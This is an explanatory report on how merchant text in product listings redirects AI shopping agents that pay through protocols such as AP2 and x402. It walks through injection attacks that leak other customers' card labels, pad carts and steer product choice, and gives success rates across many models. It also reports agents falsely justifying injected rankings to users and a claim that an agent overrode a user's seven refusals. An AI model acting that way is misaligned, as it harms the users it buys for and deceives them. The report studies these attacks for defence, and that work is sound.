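# Prompt injection and unverified task completion in AI agents that handle money

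## How does an AI agent pay for something, and what does a signed approval prove?

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, which are ordinary programs such as a product search, a checkout or a wallet. The model writes a tool call, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model then produces the next step. A shopping agent repeats this loop until it has found a product, assembled an order and paid. In 2025 companies began publishing protocols for such payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records a user's approval of a purchase in signed documents, and x402, which began at Coinbase, lets software pay for a single web request.

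Signatures let a shop or bank check that someone with authority approved an AI agent's order. Even when every signature is valid, text that the agent reads while shopping can redirect the purchase, and there may be no check after the money has moved that the agent did what the user asked.

### Why text can redirect an agent

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls as one sequence of text, and it computes its output from all of it. Conventional software can keep commands separate from data. For example, a database can store whatever a customer types as a name without ever running it as a command. Language models have no such separation. Developers can mark where outside text begins and train the model to give that text less weight. This training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in that text,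 but does not rule it out.

Prompt injection is text that exploits this to make a model follow an attacker's aims. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model through the same channel as a user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the text in content that the agent will fetch, such as a web page, an email or a product listing. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) defines the indirect form as malicious instructions that reach the agent through third-party content rather than through the user's request.

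Shopping agents are exposed to indirect prompt injection because they have to read listings written by merchants, and the user never sees most of what the agent reads. Louck and colleagues also distinguish between instructions and factual claims in such text. A model trained to distrust outside commands can refuse an instruction to alter the cart. A claim about stock, or about which shoe replaced which in a maker's range, gives the agent a premise to reason from but contains no command to refuse. Honest listings contain many such claims because buyers need them.

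Louck and colleagues describe two defences that work inside the model. StruQ uses delimiters to separate instructions from data, and SecAlign trains a model to discount injected passages. Both need access to the model, and the owner of a payment protocol may have no say over which models its partners run. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every language model and agent in a transaction as a potential attacker. AP2 relies on signed limits, which ordinary software checks, to cap the damage a misled agent can do, and does not count on defences inside the model.

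### An invented purchase

In this invented example, a user asks a shopping agent for a particular model of running shoe in size 10 and allows it to spend up to $120. One listing offers a matching pair at $95, and another offers one at $118. The user has not told the agent to prefer the cheaper pair, probably because it seemed too obvious to mention.

### The roles and the signed order in AP2

Google published version 0.1 of AP2 in September 2025. In April 2026, it released version 0.2, which added purchases made in the user's absence, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. AP2 covers only approval and payment. Product catalogues and cart changes are handled by a separate commerce protocol, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which AP2 is designed to work with. The purchase described below follows the specification. It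 is less clear whether live systems do, since Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found no complete public deployment to examine and built their own test system.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles.

| Role | Part in the purchase | What it has to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, assembles the order, presents the user's approval to the other parties | Which approvals apply to the order |
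| Merchant | Signs the order and completes it | That the approval matches the order it signed |
| Credential provider (for example, a digital wallet) | Supplies the means of payment | That the user approved this payment |
| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment for the merchant | That the means of payment covers this order |
| Trusted surface (for example, a confirmation screen in a wallet app) | Displays the approval and creates the signed version | The user's identity and consent |

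One company may fill several or all of these roles. For example, the provider of a shopping agent could also run the trusted surface and the wallet. AP2's designers expect the shopping agent to use a language model, allow one to handle communication for the merchant, the credential provider or the processor, and forbid one in the trusted surface. AP2 also requires every party to carry out its checks in deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input, even where a language model does the rest of that party's work.

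The scheme relies on two cryptographic tools, digital signatures and hashes. A digital signature is a value computed from a document with the signer's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that document. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different document with the same fingerprint.

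At checkout, the merchant writes the order into a file and signs it. A sample in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* contains an order number, the merchant's name, one pair of sneakers with size and price, a total of $199, a shipping policy and a return policy. The file's hash then goes into two more documents, which AP2 calls mandates. The Checkout Mandate approves the order and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate approves payment for the order and goes to the credential provider, the processor and in some cases the card network. According to UCP documentation, the Checkout Mandate protects the business and the Payment Mandate protects the funds.

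The `checkout_hash` field in the Checkout Mandate and the `transaction_id` field in the Payment Mandate contain the same hash, so an approval to pay for one order fails if someone attaches it to another. The Payment Mandate lists the payee, the amount and the card, but identifies the goods only by this hash, which keeps the contents of the cart from the payment side. AP2 requires a signature method with a random component for the order file, because otherwise a payment company could hash likely carts until it found a match.

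### A purchase with the user present

AP2's *Flow Examples* illustrates the sequence, which implementers need not copy exactly. In the shoe example, if the agent picks the $95 pair, the steps are as follows.

1. The user asks for the shoes. The agent searches, chooses the listing and assembles a cart with the merchant.
2. The merchant signs the order (one pair, size 10, $95) and asks for a mandate before going further.
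3. The agent retrieves the user's payment options from the credential provider and selects a card.
4. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface, which displays them to the user and asks for authentication, for example by fingerprint, and for consent.
5. The trusted surface signs both mandates, each with the hash of the merchant's order inside, and returns them to the agent.
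6. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
7. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the mandate with the current state of the cart and starts the payment.
8. The payment processor verifies the Payment Mandate and its link to the order.
9. The processor signs a Payment Receipt for the agent, the credential provider and the network. The merchant signs a Checkout Receipt for the agent.

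A person looks at the order only at step 4. AP2 notes that because the user approves the finished order, an ordinary web checkout could often replace this procedure. But the mandates describe the order the agent assembled, and AP2 does not require the trusted surface to display the listings the agent passed over. If the agent had picked the $118 pair, the user would have seen the right shoe in the right size at a permitted price, and could reasonably have approved it without learning that the same shoe was available for $95.

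AP2 allows the signature in step 5 to be made in two ways. In the first, an outside issuer, such as a bank, gives the user a digital credential, and the trusted surface signs with it. In the second, the company that provides the agent obtains the user's consent and then signs with its own key rather than the user's. That signature proves that the company vouches for the consent, and merchants have to decide for each company whether to believe it. AP2 requires the company to keep its signing key out of the agent's reach, since an agent with access to the key could approve its own purchases.

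### A purchase with the user absent

A user may want the agent to buy something later, on its own. In an example from AP2's documentation, the user wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The user won't be there to approve the finished order, so they approve limits in advance. A mandate that sets limits is called an open mandate, and one that approves a single finished order is called a closed mandate.

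The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate, the trusted surface displays them, and the user consents. For the shoes, the open Checkout Mandate could list the product identifiers of both pairs as acceptable, set the quantity to one, and name the merchants the agent may buy from. The open Payment Mandate could cap the payment at $120 and name the same merchants as permitted payees. It also contains the hash of the open Checkout Mandate, which ties the spending limit to this purchase. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without the agent's secret key. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish the task, and the sample mandates in the documentation expire after an hour.

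The user then leaves. The agent assembles a cart, the merchant signs the order as before, and the agent selects the open mandates that fit. It writes the two closed mandates itself and signs them with its own key. Each closed mandate contains the hash of the merchant's order and a second hash that links it to its open mandate. The credential provider receives the open and closed Payment Mandates, and the merchant receives the open and closed Checkout Mandates. The remaining steps for the token, payment and receipts are the same as when the user is present.

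Because the agent signed the order, the limits now replace the user's review. The merchant has to confirm that every item in the cart matches an entry in the open mandate, in the right quantity. In AP2's example, the mandate is for one pair of shoes, in red or blue, and one pair of socks. A cart with both pairs of shoes fails, and so does a cart without the socks. Under the same rule, a cart with an item the user never asked for would also fail. The credential provider compares the amount and the payee with the limits in the open Payment Mandate. A limit that a party does not recognise counts as breached. A merchant or credential provider that cannot confirm a limit may return an error, and the agent can then ask the user to approve the finished order directly.

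In the shoe example, an order at $95 and an order at $118 both pass all of these checks. AP2's ready-made limits cover merchants, items, quantities, amounts, means of payment, dates and repeat purchases, but none of them ranks one acceptable order above another. Developers may define new kinds of limit, but a rule such as "the cheapest matching pair" would be hard to enforce because the merchant checking it would need to know every other seller's price. The user could set the ceiling at $100 instead, but would need to know the prices beforehand, and finding them is part of the work people delegate to an agent.

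The shopping agent writes the limits. AP2 does not specify how the agent works out what the user wants, so how well the item numbers and amounts match a spoken request depends on the model and on the user reading the confirmation screen carefully. Aviv and colleagues require every party in a secure AP2 system to enforce the limits, but they explicitly do not assume that the limits represent the user's intent.

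### What the receipts contain

Each receipt contains a status (success or error), the issuer, the time and the hash of the corresponding closed mandate. A successful Checkout Receipt adds an order number. A Payment Receipt adds a payment identifier and, after a successful payment, may contain confirmation numbers from the processor and the network. Neither receipt has a field for shipment or delivery.

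In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hash of the merchant's order, verifies both mandates against it and confirms that each receipt refers to the right mandate. According to AP2, the mandates can then serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". The specification does not settle how long anyone must keep these records, how an investigator obtains them, or who wins the dispute.

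### Names in the older version

Much of the research on AP2 uses the terms from version 0.1, which had an Intent Mandate, a Cart Mandate and a Payment Mandate. These correspond only roughly to the terms in later versions.

| Version 0.1 | Nearest equivalent in version 0.2 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Intent Mandate | Open Checkout Mandate and open Payment Mandate | Limits that software can check replace a description in ordinary language |
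| Cart Mandate | The merchant's signed order and the closed Checkout Mandate | The merchant's offer and the user's approval are now separate documents |
| Payment Mandate | Closed Payment Mandate | It now authorises payment for one order; before, it chiefly informed the card network and the card issuer that an agent took part |

The change to the Intent Mandate most affects what an approval can prove. A version 0.1 sample in the AP2 documentation contains the request "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size" and leaves the merchant and product number fields empty. A signature on that request proves that the user agreed to it, but no program can decide whether a pair of shoes is cool. Under version 0.1, the merchant decided whether the request was clear enough to fill and could bring the user back if it wasn't. Version 0.2 sets narrower limits that software can check an order against.

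"Signed the cart" can mean that the merchant promised to supply the goods or that the user approved them. In the text of AP2 version 0.1, the merchant generates the Cart Mandate and the user signs it, but the sample file carries the merchant's signature. AP2's guidance on AP2 and UCP treats UCP's checkout object, which is the merchant's offer, as the functional equivalent of the Cart Mandate.

### Paying for a web request with x402

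x402 handles smaller and faster purchases, such as a single query to a data service. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, describe the exchange. The agent requests something from a server. The server replies with status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's original standard had reserved and left unused, together with a quote: the currency, the payee, the amount and a nonce, a value that the payment system accepts only once. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment authorisation attached. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, an intermediary that checks the signature and the payer's balance, and then prepares the response, before or while the facilitator settles the payment on a blockchain. Nearly all payments use USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Ling and colleagues put the total at about 130 million transactions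 by May 2026, with monthly volume below its peak of late 2025. The agent's signature covers the payee, the amount, the nonce and an expiry time. It does not cover the thing requested, so x402 on its own has no counterpart to the Checkout Mandate. An AP2 purchase can use x402 as its means of payment, and AP2's documentation includes a sample that does so.

### What a valid signature proves

When the user was present, a valid pair of AP2 mandates proves that the holder of a particular key approved a particular order, from a named merchant at a stated price, and that nobody altered the order afterwards. When the user was absent, the pair proves that the user's side approved a set of limits, that the agent approved an order, and that the order fell within those limits. This makes it hard for a customer who bought the shoes to claim that a stranger did, and it prevents the merchant from raising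 the price after the approval. Version 0.2 also has specific rules to address attempts to use an approval twice. Aviv and colleagues explain that the proof depends on conditions mathematics cannot guarantee. The confirmation screen has to display the order faithfully, the keys have to stay secret, and each party has to carry out its own checks rather than rely on another party's.

Even with all of those conditions met, the signatures do not prove that the user wanted that order. One of the common disputes listed in version 0.1 of AP2 involves an agent that picks blue shoes instead of red and a user who approves the cart without noticing. The signed cart contains the blue shoes, so it is evidence against the user. In the invented purchase, the records for the $118 pair would look as sound as those for the $95 pair, whether the agent chose at random, misread a page or followed text that a seller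 had planted. Aviv and colleagues conclude that in version 0.2, too, valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent when someone has manipulated what the agent read beforehand.

The signatures also don't prove that anything arrived. The merchant signs the order as a promise to supply the goods, and the Checkout Receipt confirms that the merchant accepted the approval. If a merchant takes the money and never ships, the table in AP2 compares the mandate and the payment confirmation with "the absence of a valid shipping/fulfillment confirmation". That confirmation has to come from outside the mandates, and even a genuine one would show only that a parcel was sent. It would not show what was inside, and the mandates and receipts would be the same whether the box contained a size 8 or a size 10.

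## How can text in a product listing change what an agent buys?

Text in a product listing can change what an agent buys because the merchant writes it and the agent reads it while choosing. In AP2, the signatures come after the agent has read the listing.

1. The merchant fills in its listing. Fields such as price and product number have a fixed format. The label and the description hold whatever the merchant chooses to write.
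2. The agent searches for products, and the descriptions join the user's request in the text the model works from.
3. The model produces its next step, which may be to recommend a product, add something to the cart or call the wallet.
4. Ordinary software carries out the step. Once the cart is complete, the merchant signs the order.
5. The user, or the agent in the user's absence, approves the order, and the other parties verify it.

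The checks in step 5 compare the signed documents with each other and with any limits. AP2's sample order has no field for the product description or for the listings the agent rejected, so the checks give the same result whether or not the description was honest.

The attacker needs very little access. Louck and colleagues assume the attacker is a merchant that a marketplace has admitted in the normal way. The merchant controls the free text in its listings, the order of its products and the carts it signs. It cannot change the user's request, the wallet, the model or the agent's standing instructions.

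### What the text can redirect

Louck and colleagues divide the attacks by the part of the purchase that goes wrong: the lookup of a payment credential, the contents of the order, or the choice of product.

In AP2's sample system, the shopping agent asks the wallet for payment options by sending an email address, which the model fills in. A malicious product description can include an instruction to look up another customer as well. If the model complies, the wallet returns a label for that customer's card, such as the brand and last four digits, and the label enters the text the agent works from. No mandate covers this step because it happens before a cart exists. Louck and colleagues call the attack Vault Whisper. It works because the sample wallet accepts whichever address the agent sends, and they acknowledge that a correctly built access check at the wallet would prevent the leak.

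Instructions in a product description can also alter the order, in an attack called Branded Whisper. The agent may add an item nobody asked for, enter a price above the displayed one, or direct the payment to a different merchant. In the shoe example, the agent might add a $20 pair of socks to the cart with the $95 shoes. If the user is present, the socks appear on the confirmation screen. If the user is absent, AP2 makes the merchant responsible for checking the items against the user's limits, but here the merchant is the attacker. The credential provider sees only a $115 payment to a permitted payee, under a $120 ceiling. A program that kept a copy of the listing could still detect that the order doesn't match it.

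A merchant can change which product an agent buys by putting a false statement in a listing, such as that a cheaper product has sold out or that a costlier one has replaced it. The agent then recommends the costlier product and adds it to the cart at its advertised price. Louck and colleagues call this Selection Whisper. Comparing the order with the listing does not reveal the manipulation, because the two match.

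### How the $118 pair passes every check

Suppose the seller of the $118 pair in the shoe example falsely writes in that pair's description that the $95 pair is no longer available. The claim doesn't mention a cart, payment or agent, and a human shopper could see the same claim on an ordinary shop page.

If the model treats the claim as true, only the $118 offer can be filled, not the $95 one, so recommending the $118 pair is reasonable. The agent builds the cart, and the parties check it.

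| Check | What the checking party finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant's signature | The merchant signed an order for one pair at $118, its advertised price | Pass |
| Hashes in the two mandates | Both match the signed order | Pass |
| User's approval (user present) | The right shoe, in size 10, for less than $120 | Pass, unless the user knows about the $95 pair |
| Items and quantity (user absent) | A listed product number, quantity one | Pass |
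| Merchant and payee (user absent) | A seller the user permitted | Pass |
| Amount (user absent) | $118, below the $120 ceiling | Pass |

The user pays $23 more than necessary and receives the shoes they asked for. Louck and colleagues confirmed that a program can't detect anything wrong with such orders. Their own checks, which go further than AP2's and compare each cart with a saved copy of the listing, rejected none of 68 carts from successful attacks of this kind on two models.

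AP2's security guidance covers this case under the heading "Manipulated Discovery" and offers two protections. The merchant's signature protects the integrity of the offer, which helps if somebody else tampers with it but not if the merchant itself is misleading the agent. The limits in the open mandate should, according to the guidance, keep the worst-case impact "strictly bounded". They do limit the loss, but how much depends on the ceiling the user sets. With a $120 ceiling, the false claim can cost the user at most $25 more than the cheaper pair. A user who set the ceiling at $300 to avoid being asked again could overpay by up to $205.

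### How much a sentence is worth

Sellers also influence agents with sentences that may be true. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured that influence in money. They took pairs of headphones and pairs of coffee machines with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and added one sentence of ordinary marketing to the description of one product in each pair, such as a best-seller claim, an expert recommendation or a low-stock notice. They then asked a model which of the two products it would recommend. They raised the price of the product with the added sentence in steps, up to 26%, and recorded the premium at which the model chose it only half the time.

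The study used 113,472 trials on seven models. When prices were equal, agents chose products with each of six kinds of sentence at least 95% of the time, so a simple count of choices would have rated the six about the same. Measured as an equivalent price difference, their effects ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or about $1.50 to $20 on a $95 pair of shoes.

The $118 pair costs 24% more than the $95 pair, which is above all six figures. If the results carried over to shoes, none of those sentences would lead agents to choose the more expensive pair half the time, although they would still choose it sometimes. A false claim that the cheaper pair is no longer available probably works differently, because it removes the competing offer and therefore the price gap.

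The experiment was much simpler than real shopping, since the models only saw two product cards and answered "Left" or "Right", with no search or payment. The main test model was GPT-4o, from 2024. With a few of the added sentences, the models still chose the product at a 26% premium, so the full value of those sentences is unknown. Buecheler and colleagues point out that following a cue need not be a mistake, since a true best-seller claim carries information. They also found that models tend to favour whichever product comes first, which gives a merchant who controls the order of its products another way to influence the choice.

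### The first test on AP2

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi and Zhu (2026) published what Louck and colleagues believe to be the first prompt injection attacks on AP2. Debi and Zhu built a shopping system on version 0.1 of the protocol. Every agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the products and customers were fictional. The user's task was always to buy a new pair of basketball shoes.

The merchant in this system also had an agent, which searched the catalogue and returned a ranked list. Debi and Zhu first ran it without injected text. The user wanted shoes for outdoor use, and the agent favoured products whose descriptions mentioned the outdoors. They then edited the description of a court shoe to include a false claim of a brand partnership and an instruction to rank that shoe first. The agent consistently put it at the top of the list, even when other shoes suited the request better,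 and justified the ranking by falsely telling the user that the shoe was the best match. A user reviewing the recommendation would therefore have seen a plausible explanation and no sign that the injected text had caused it.

Their other attack got the credential provider's agent to return another customer's data. A user supplied the malicious text during the identity check, so the result shows poor separation between accounts and is little evidence about product listings. Louck and colleagues later adapted the idea so that the text came from a merchant and the user was honest.

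Louck and colleagues describe Debi and Zhu's earlier test as ten trials of a single task with one example of each attack. They also write that it had no benign baseline, although Debi and Zhu did describe how the agent behaved without injected text. The bigger weakness is that one task and one altered listing cannot show how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere. Moving a product to the top of a list also doesn't show that the agent would order it.

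### Attacks on AP2's own sample system

Louck and colleagues ran a larger test on the sample system that Google publishes with AP2 version 0.2.0, without changing its source code. They ran all the roles on their own machines and filled the wallet with 51 fictional users. For the full attack on the order, they also added a malicious merchant with a lookalike identifier.

The sample code includes two shopping agents. The researchers tested the one for purchases with the user present, which writes both mandates without any limits. The other agent, for purchases with the user absent, sets a list of permitted payees and a range of amounts, but the researchers did not test it live against false product claims.

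The table gives their main results, with 95% intervals that allow for the small number of attempts. The last row comes from a separate table of results by model.

| What the text redirected | Model | Attempts | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential lookup | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% (78.6–95.7) |
| Contents of the order | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% (42.3–68.8) |
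| Choice of product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% (63.4–81.4) |
| Choice of product | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90 | 23.3% (15.8–33.1) |

Louck and colleagues quote a 73.3% success rate for the false claim beside the other two rates, but that figure comes from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is the default in the sample agents' documentation, the false claim succeeded in only 23.3% of attempts, making it the weakest of the three attacks on that model. The comparison between attacks is rough because the sets of scenarios differ, but it does not fit their broader argument that models are worse at resisting false claims than instructions. Their support for that argument comes mainly from other models, and susceptibility varies widely between models.

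#### What counted as a success

Each attack had its own test of success. The credential lookup counted as successful if the agent queried the wallet with an address other than the user's. Mentioning the address in a reply was not enough. Elsewhere, Louck and colleagues describe a stricter rule that also required the wallet to return the other customer's card label.

For the order, an attempt counted if the signed cart contained an item the listing had not displayed, a changed price, or a total that did not equal the sum of its lines. The paper's description of the scoring program lists different criteria, including the attacker's product, the wrong brand and a price more than 10% above the user's ceiling. A genuine product at its displayed price could count under one description but not the other, so it is not entirely clear what the 56% measures.

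An attempt to change the agent's choice of product counted as a success if the agent recommended the more expensive item. The researchers used a program that analyzes each reply clause by clause, because an agent can name a product while advising against it, and a simple search for the name would have counted those replies too. They confirmed the program's results by hand for the model that scored 73.3%. Across 2,391 labelled replies, the program's agreement with independent readers was 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

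These rates measure wallet queries, signed carts and recommendations, not completed payments. If the user is present for the purchase, they could still refuse the order.

#### How the wording was developed

The rates for the two instruction attacks come from the last of three rounds of wording. Louck and colleagues refined the wording against a system with no added defences, changing only the text and keeping the model and scoring fixed. The rate rose from 32% to 60% to 90% for the credential attack, and from 14% to 34% to 56% for the attack on the order.

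The final figures therefore describe an attacker who can practise on a copy of the target, which is realistic here because AP2's sample code is public. The first-round figures probably better describe a merchant who writes one malicious description without testing it. The false claims varied more, with the 90 scenarios covering 15 kinds of product and 16 ways of framing the claim. The attack also worked in ten languages. It succeeded 81.1% of the time overall, from 44.4% in Russian to 100% in German, Spanish and Japanese.

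The false claim also worked outside AP2. The researchers tried it on Fetch.ai's uAgents, a framework for exchanging messages between agents, and on CoralOS, where a coordinator chooses among agents in a marketplace. The agent switched to the more expensive product in 30 of 30 trials on uAgents and 29 of 30 on CoralOS. Without the added sentence, it did not switch in any of the 30 trials on either system. Any agent that reads a merchant's text and chooses for a user is therefore potentially exposed, and AP2's mandates are not the source of the problem.

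Louck and colleagues also propose a defence, A-VIP, and a serious attack strengthens the case for it. Their finding of a credential leak has some outside support, because the protocol vendor's vulnerability reward programme accepted it as a bug of moderate severity. When they wrote the paper, the fix was still in progress and the vendor was reviewing their separate report on false claims.

### Claims that the attack gets past the user

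If the user is present, the confirmation screen is the last chance to notice a redirected purchase. Bhorpe, Bhujang and Behera, in *Poisoned Mandates*, a poster at the security conference DEF CON 34, claim that text in a single product description can defeat that protection too. All three work at Repello AI, an AI security company. They ran their attacks on AP2's reference implementation and list five outcomes:

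- the agent presented the wrong product;
- the agent overrode a user who had refused seven times;
- the attack passed eight points at which a person was supposed to be involved, including a one-time password;
- the agent disparaged a competing product with invented reviews;
- one malicious listing corrupted a separate purchase that the user made later.

Bhorpe and colleagues report that every attack ended in a validly signed payment mandate for a transaction the user had not approved. This is a much stronger claim than that a listing swayed an agent's recommendation. If the attack on the later purchase worked as reported, a listing could also harm a user long after the agent had read it. The poster's abstract does not name a model, give the number of attempts or explain how the agent got past the one-time password, so the result is best treated as a claim until a full report is available.

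### When the text raises the spending limit

A listing can also influence the user's limits, because the agent may read merchants' text before it drafts those limits. Aviv and colleagues include this route in a catalogue of 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2, grouped by what the attacker corrupts.

| Family | Threats | Rated high | What the attacker corrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | 10 | 2 | The information from which an agent forms a mandate |
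| Authority spoofing | 9 | 1 | The link between a signature and the party responsible for it |
| Supply chain and trust roots | 13 | 3 | The software, models and directories that the system trusts |
| State binding | 9 | 1 | The link between an approval and the transaction that uses it |
| Accountability | 7 | 1 | The record of who did what |

Malicious product text is a form of semantic manipulation, which falls under a threat called pre-signing context poisoning. Its severity score is 7.2 out of 10, just inside the high band, which starts at 7.0. The score averages a conventional software vulnerability rating (8.3 here) with a rating of how much an agent's autonomy, tools and other features make the problem worse (6.5). That average is then multiplied by 0.97 because the attack has been demonstrated but is not known to have been used against live systems. The scores assume no defences and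 do not measure how often an attack would succeed.

A single rater assigned the original scores. Aviv and colleagues then asked eight people from universities and industry to rate a sample of 25 threats, and their answers led to the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. The researchers also ran an automated threat-modelling tool on five versions of an AP2 system to look for gaps in the catalogue. The tool generated 124 threat scenarios, all of which matched entries already in the catalogue. However, it worked from the researchers' own description of AP2, which may have made a match more likely.

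Aviv and colleagues ran five demonstrations that cover the eight threats rated high. They used their own test system because Google's public code implements only part of the protocol. One demonstration uses a merchant's text to raise a spending limit. The rest exploit other weaknesses, such as a wallet provider that mixes up different merchants' data.

In that demonstration, a user wants an agent to buy one camera for no more than $50 while they are away. The shopping agent consists of several smaller agents. One of them compares the proposed limits with the request and is supposed to warn the user about any difference, but a software update has loosened this checking agent's instructions, so it now accepts differences that the surrounding text appears to justify. According to the merchant's catalogue, a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and the payee will be decided at checkout.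 The merchant's price-quoting tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee.

The agent copies this text from the listing into the open mandate, which now has an $80 ceiling and no restriction on the payee. The confirmation screen presents the new terms as leeway for the checkout, without any warning, and the user approves them. The merchant later charges $80 for the same camera, which is within the signed limits.

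This attack is harder to carry out than a false claim about stock. Aviv and colleagues designed it so that it works only if the instructions have been loosened, the merchant controls a tool and the user accepts the explanation for the higher ceiling. They do not report a success rate.

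## Do newer models resist this kind of text?

Newer models mostly resist planted instructions better than their predecessors, but their record against false factual claims is mixed. When Louck and colleagues tried such claims on models from three companies, one recent model almost never acted on them, while some of Google's newer models acted on them more often than the versions they replaced.

### False claims across nineteen models

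Louck and colleagues ran their false-claim attack on seventeen Google models and one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Google models ranged from small Gemma models, which anyone can download, to the large Pro models. The attack succeeds when the model recommends the more expensive product.

The success rate on Google's models ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%. The table follows three of Google's product lines from version to version.

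| Google line | Version 2.5 | Version 3 or 3.1 | Version 3.5 | Version 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 23.3% | 73.3% | 50.0% | – |
| Flash | 55.1% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 48.1% |
| Pro | 61.9% | 67.1% | – | – |

Both later Flash-Lite versions were clearly worse than the first. The Flash line became clearly worse between versions 2.5 and 3 but had recovered by version 3.6. The 95% intervals for its oldest and newest versions overlap, so the line did not clearly improve across its four versions. The largest Gemma models went from 51.1% in the second generation to 60.7% in the third and 67.0% in the fourth.

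More capable models did no better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 61.9% after the limit on reply length was raised. The first measurement was zero because the lower limit had cut off the model's replies before they named a product, and the scoring program had counted them as refusals.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recommended the more expensive product in 41.1% of its replies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did so in 1.2% (95% interval 0.2% to 6.5%). Louck and colleagues read Opus 5's replies to find out why, and found that it declined to recommend the unfamiliar premium brand, checked availability with the merchant, or suggested a third product. To respond in these ways, the model only had to treat the merchant's claim as unconfirmed, without recognising an attack.

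Louck and colleagues conclude that resistance does not correlate with vendor, price or capability. Their results for Google's models support the conclusion about capability, but they tested only two models from other companies, too few to settle the question of vendor. For price, they cite a separate test that ran the credential lookup attack twenty times on each of eight models. Two models with the same price leaked another customer's card label in 95% and 85% of attempts. Because both failed badly, comparing them doesn't show whether a buyer could get a resistant model for the same price.

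### The same aim, worded as an instruction and as a claim

Training a model to ignore commands in outside text does not teach it to resist false claims, which contain no commands. A shopping agent also cannot ignore every statement about stock, because it would then recommend products that had sold out. To resist a false claim, the agent has to check it against another source, ask the user, or give it little weight until something confirms it. Louck and colleagues therefore place false claims outside the class of attacks that SecAlign's training covers.

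Researchers compared two ways of getting an agent to choose a product. In the first, the merchant's text included an instruction to choose it. Recent Opus models followed that instruction in 3.3% to 4.4% of 90 scenarios, while two of xAI's Grok models followed it in 52.2% and 58.9%. In the second, the text included a claim that the product was the in-stock successor to a cheaper one. Across 27 models from six organisations, that claim worked in 71.8% of trials.

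The claim was tested in 32 scenarios per model, and the results varied widely:

| Model | Acted on the false claim |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84.4% |
| Mistral Large | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.1% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% |

The most direct comparison is for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which followed the instruction in 7 of 90 scenarios (about 8%) and acted on the claim in 9 of 32 (about 28%). The two sets of scenarios differed in more than wording, so Louck and colleagues treat the gap as a sign of the effect's direction, not a measurement of its size.

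In their other results, false claims were harder to resist than planted instructions for only some models. Gemma 4 31B leaked a card label in only 5% of attempts when the text told it to, but acted on a false product claim in 67%. Claude 3 Haiku showed the reverse pattern, at 85% and 30%, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default in AP2's sample. The comparison is rough because the attacks ask for different actions, but it suggests that a model's score against planted instructions is a poor predictor of how it will handle a false claim.

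Louck and colleagues also tried false claims about the transaction itself, such as a higher final price, an accessory that supposedly could not be removed, or a different payee. Nearly every model included these in the cart, and only Opus 5 raised them with the user.

### A consumer assistant

A finished product may have protections that the model alone lacks, so Louck and colleagues also tested Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the false claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it and recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials. When they put the same sentence on an ordinary web page and had the assistant fetch the page, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials.

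Each trial used a new session, and a code on the page confirmed that the assistant had retrieved it. Three other wordings succeeded in 7, 11 and 12 of twelve trials. With the claim removed, the assistant never recommended the more expensive product. The premium version did little better than the default one. It acted on the claim in 11 of 13 trials and refused in the other two, once correctly describing the text as a test of indirect prompt injection.

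Louck and colleagues infer that the assistant filters text supplied by the user but not pages it fetches. They could only observe the product from outside, so the cause may be something else. The samples are also small, and the researchers advise reading the rates as an upper bound. But the assistant failed to resist injected text in fetched pages, which is where a shopping agent gets its product information.

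### What developers report for their own models

AI developers publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both give results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark was developed from a competition in which participants tried to make frontier models take harmful actions, including data theft and unintended financial transactions. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen.

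The table shows how often attacks succeeded. Where it gives fifteen attempts, the figure is the chance that at least one of them worked.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 1 | 0.2% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 1 | 3.1% | Anthropic |
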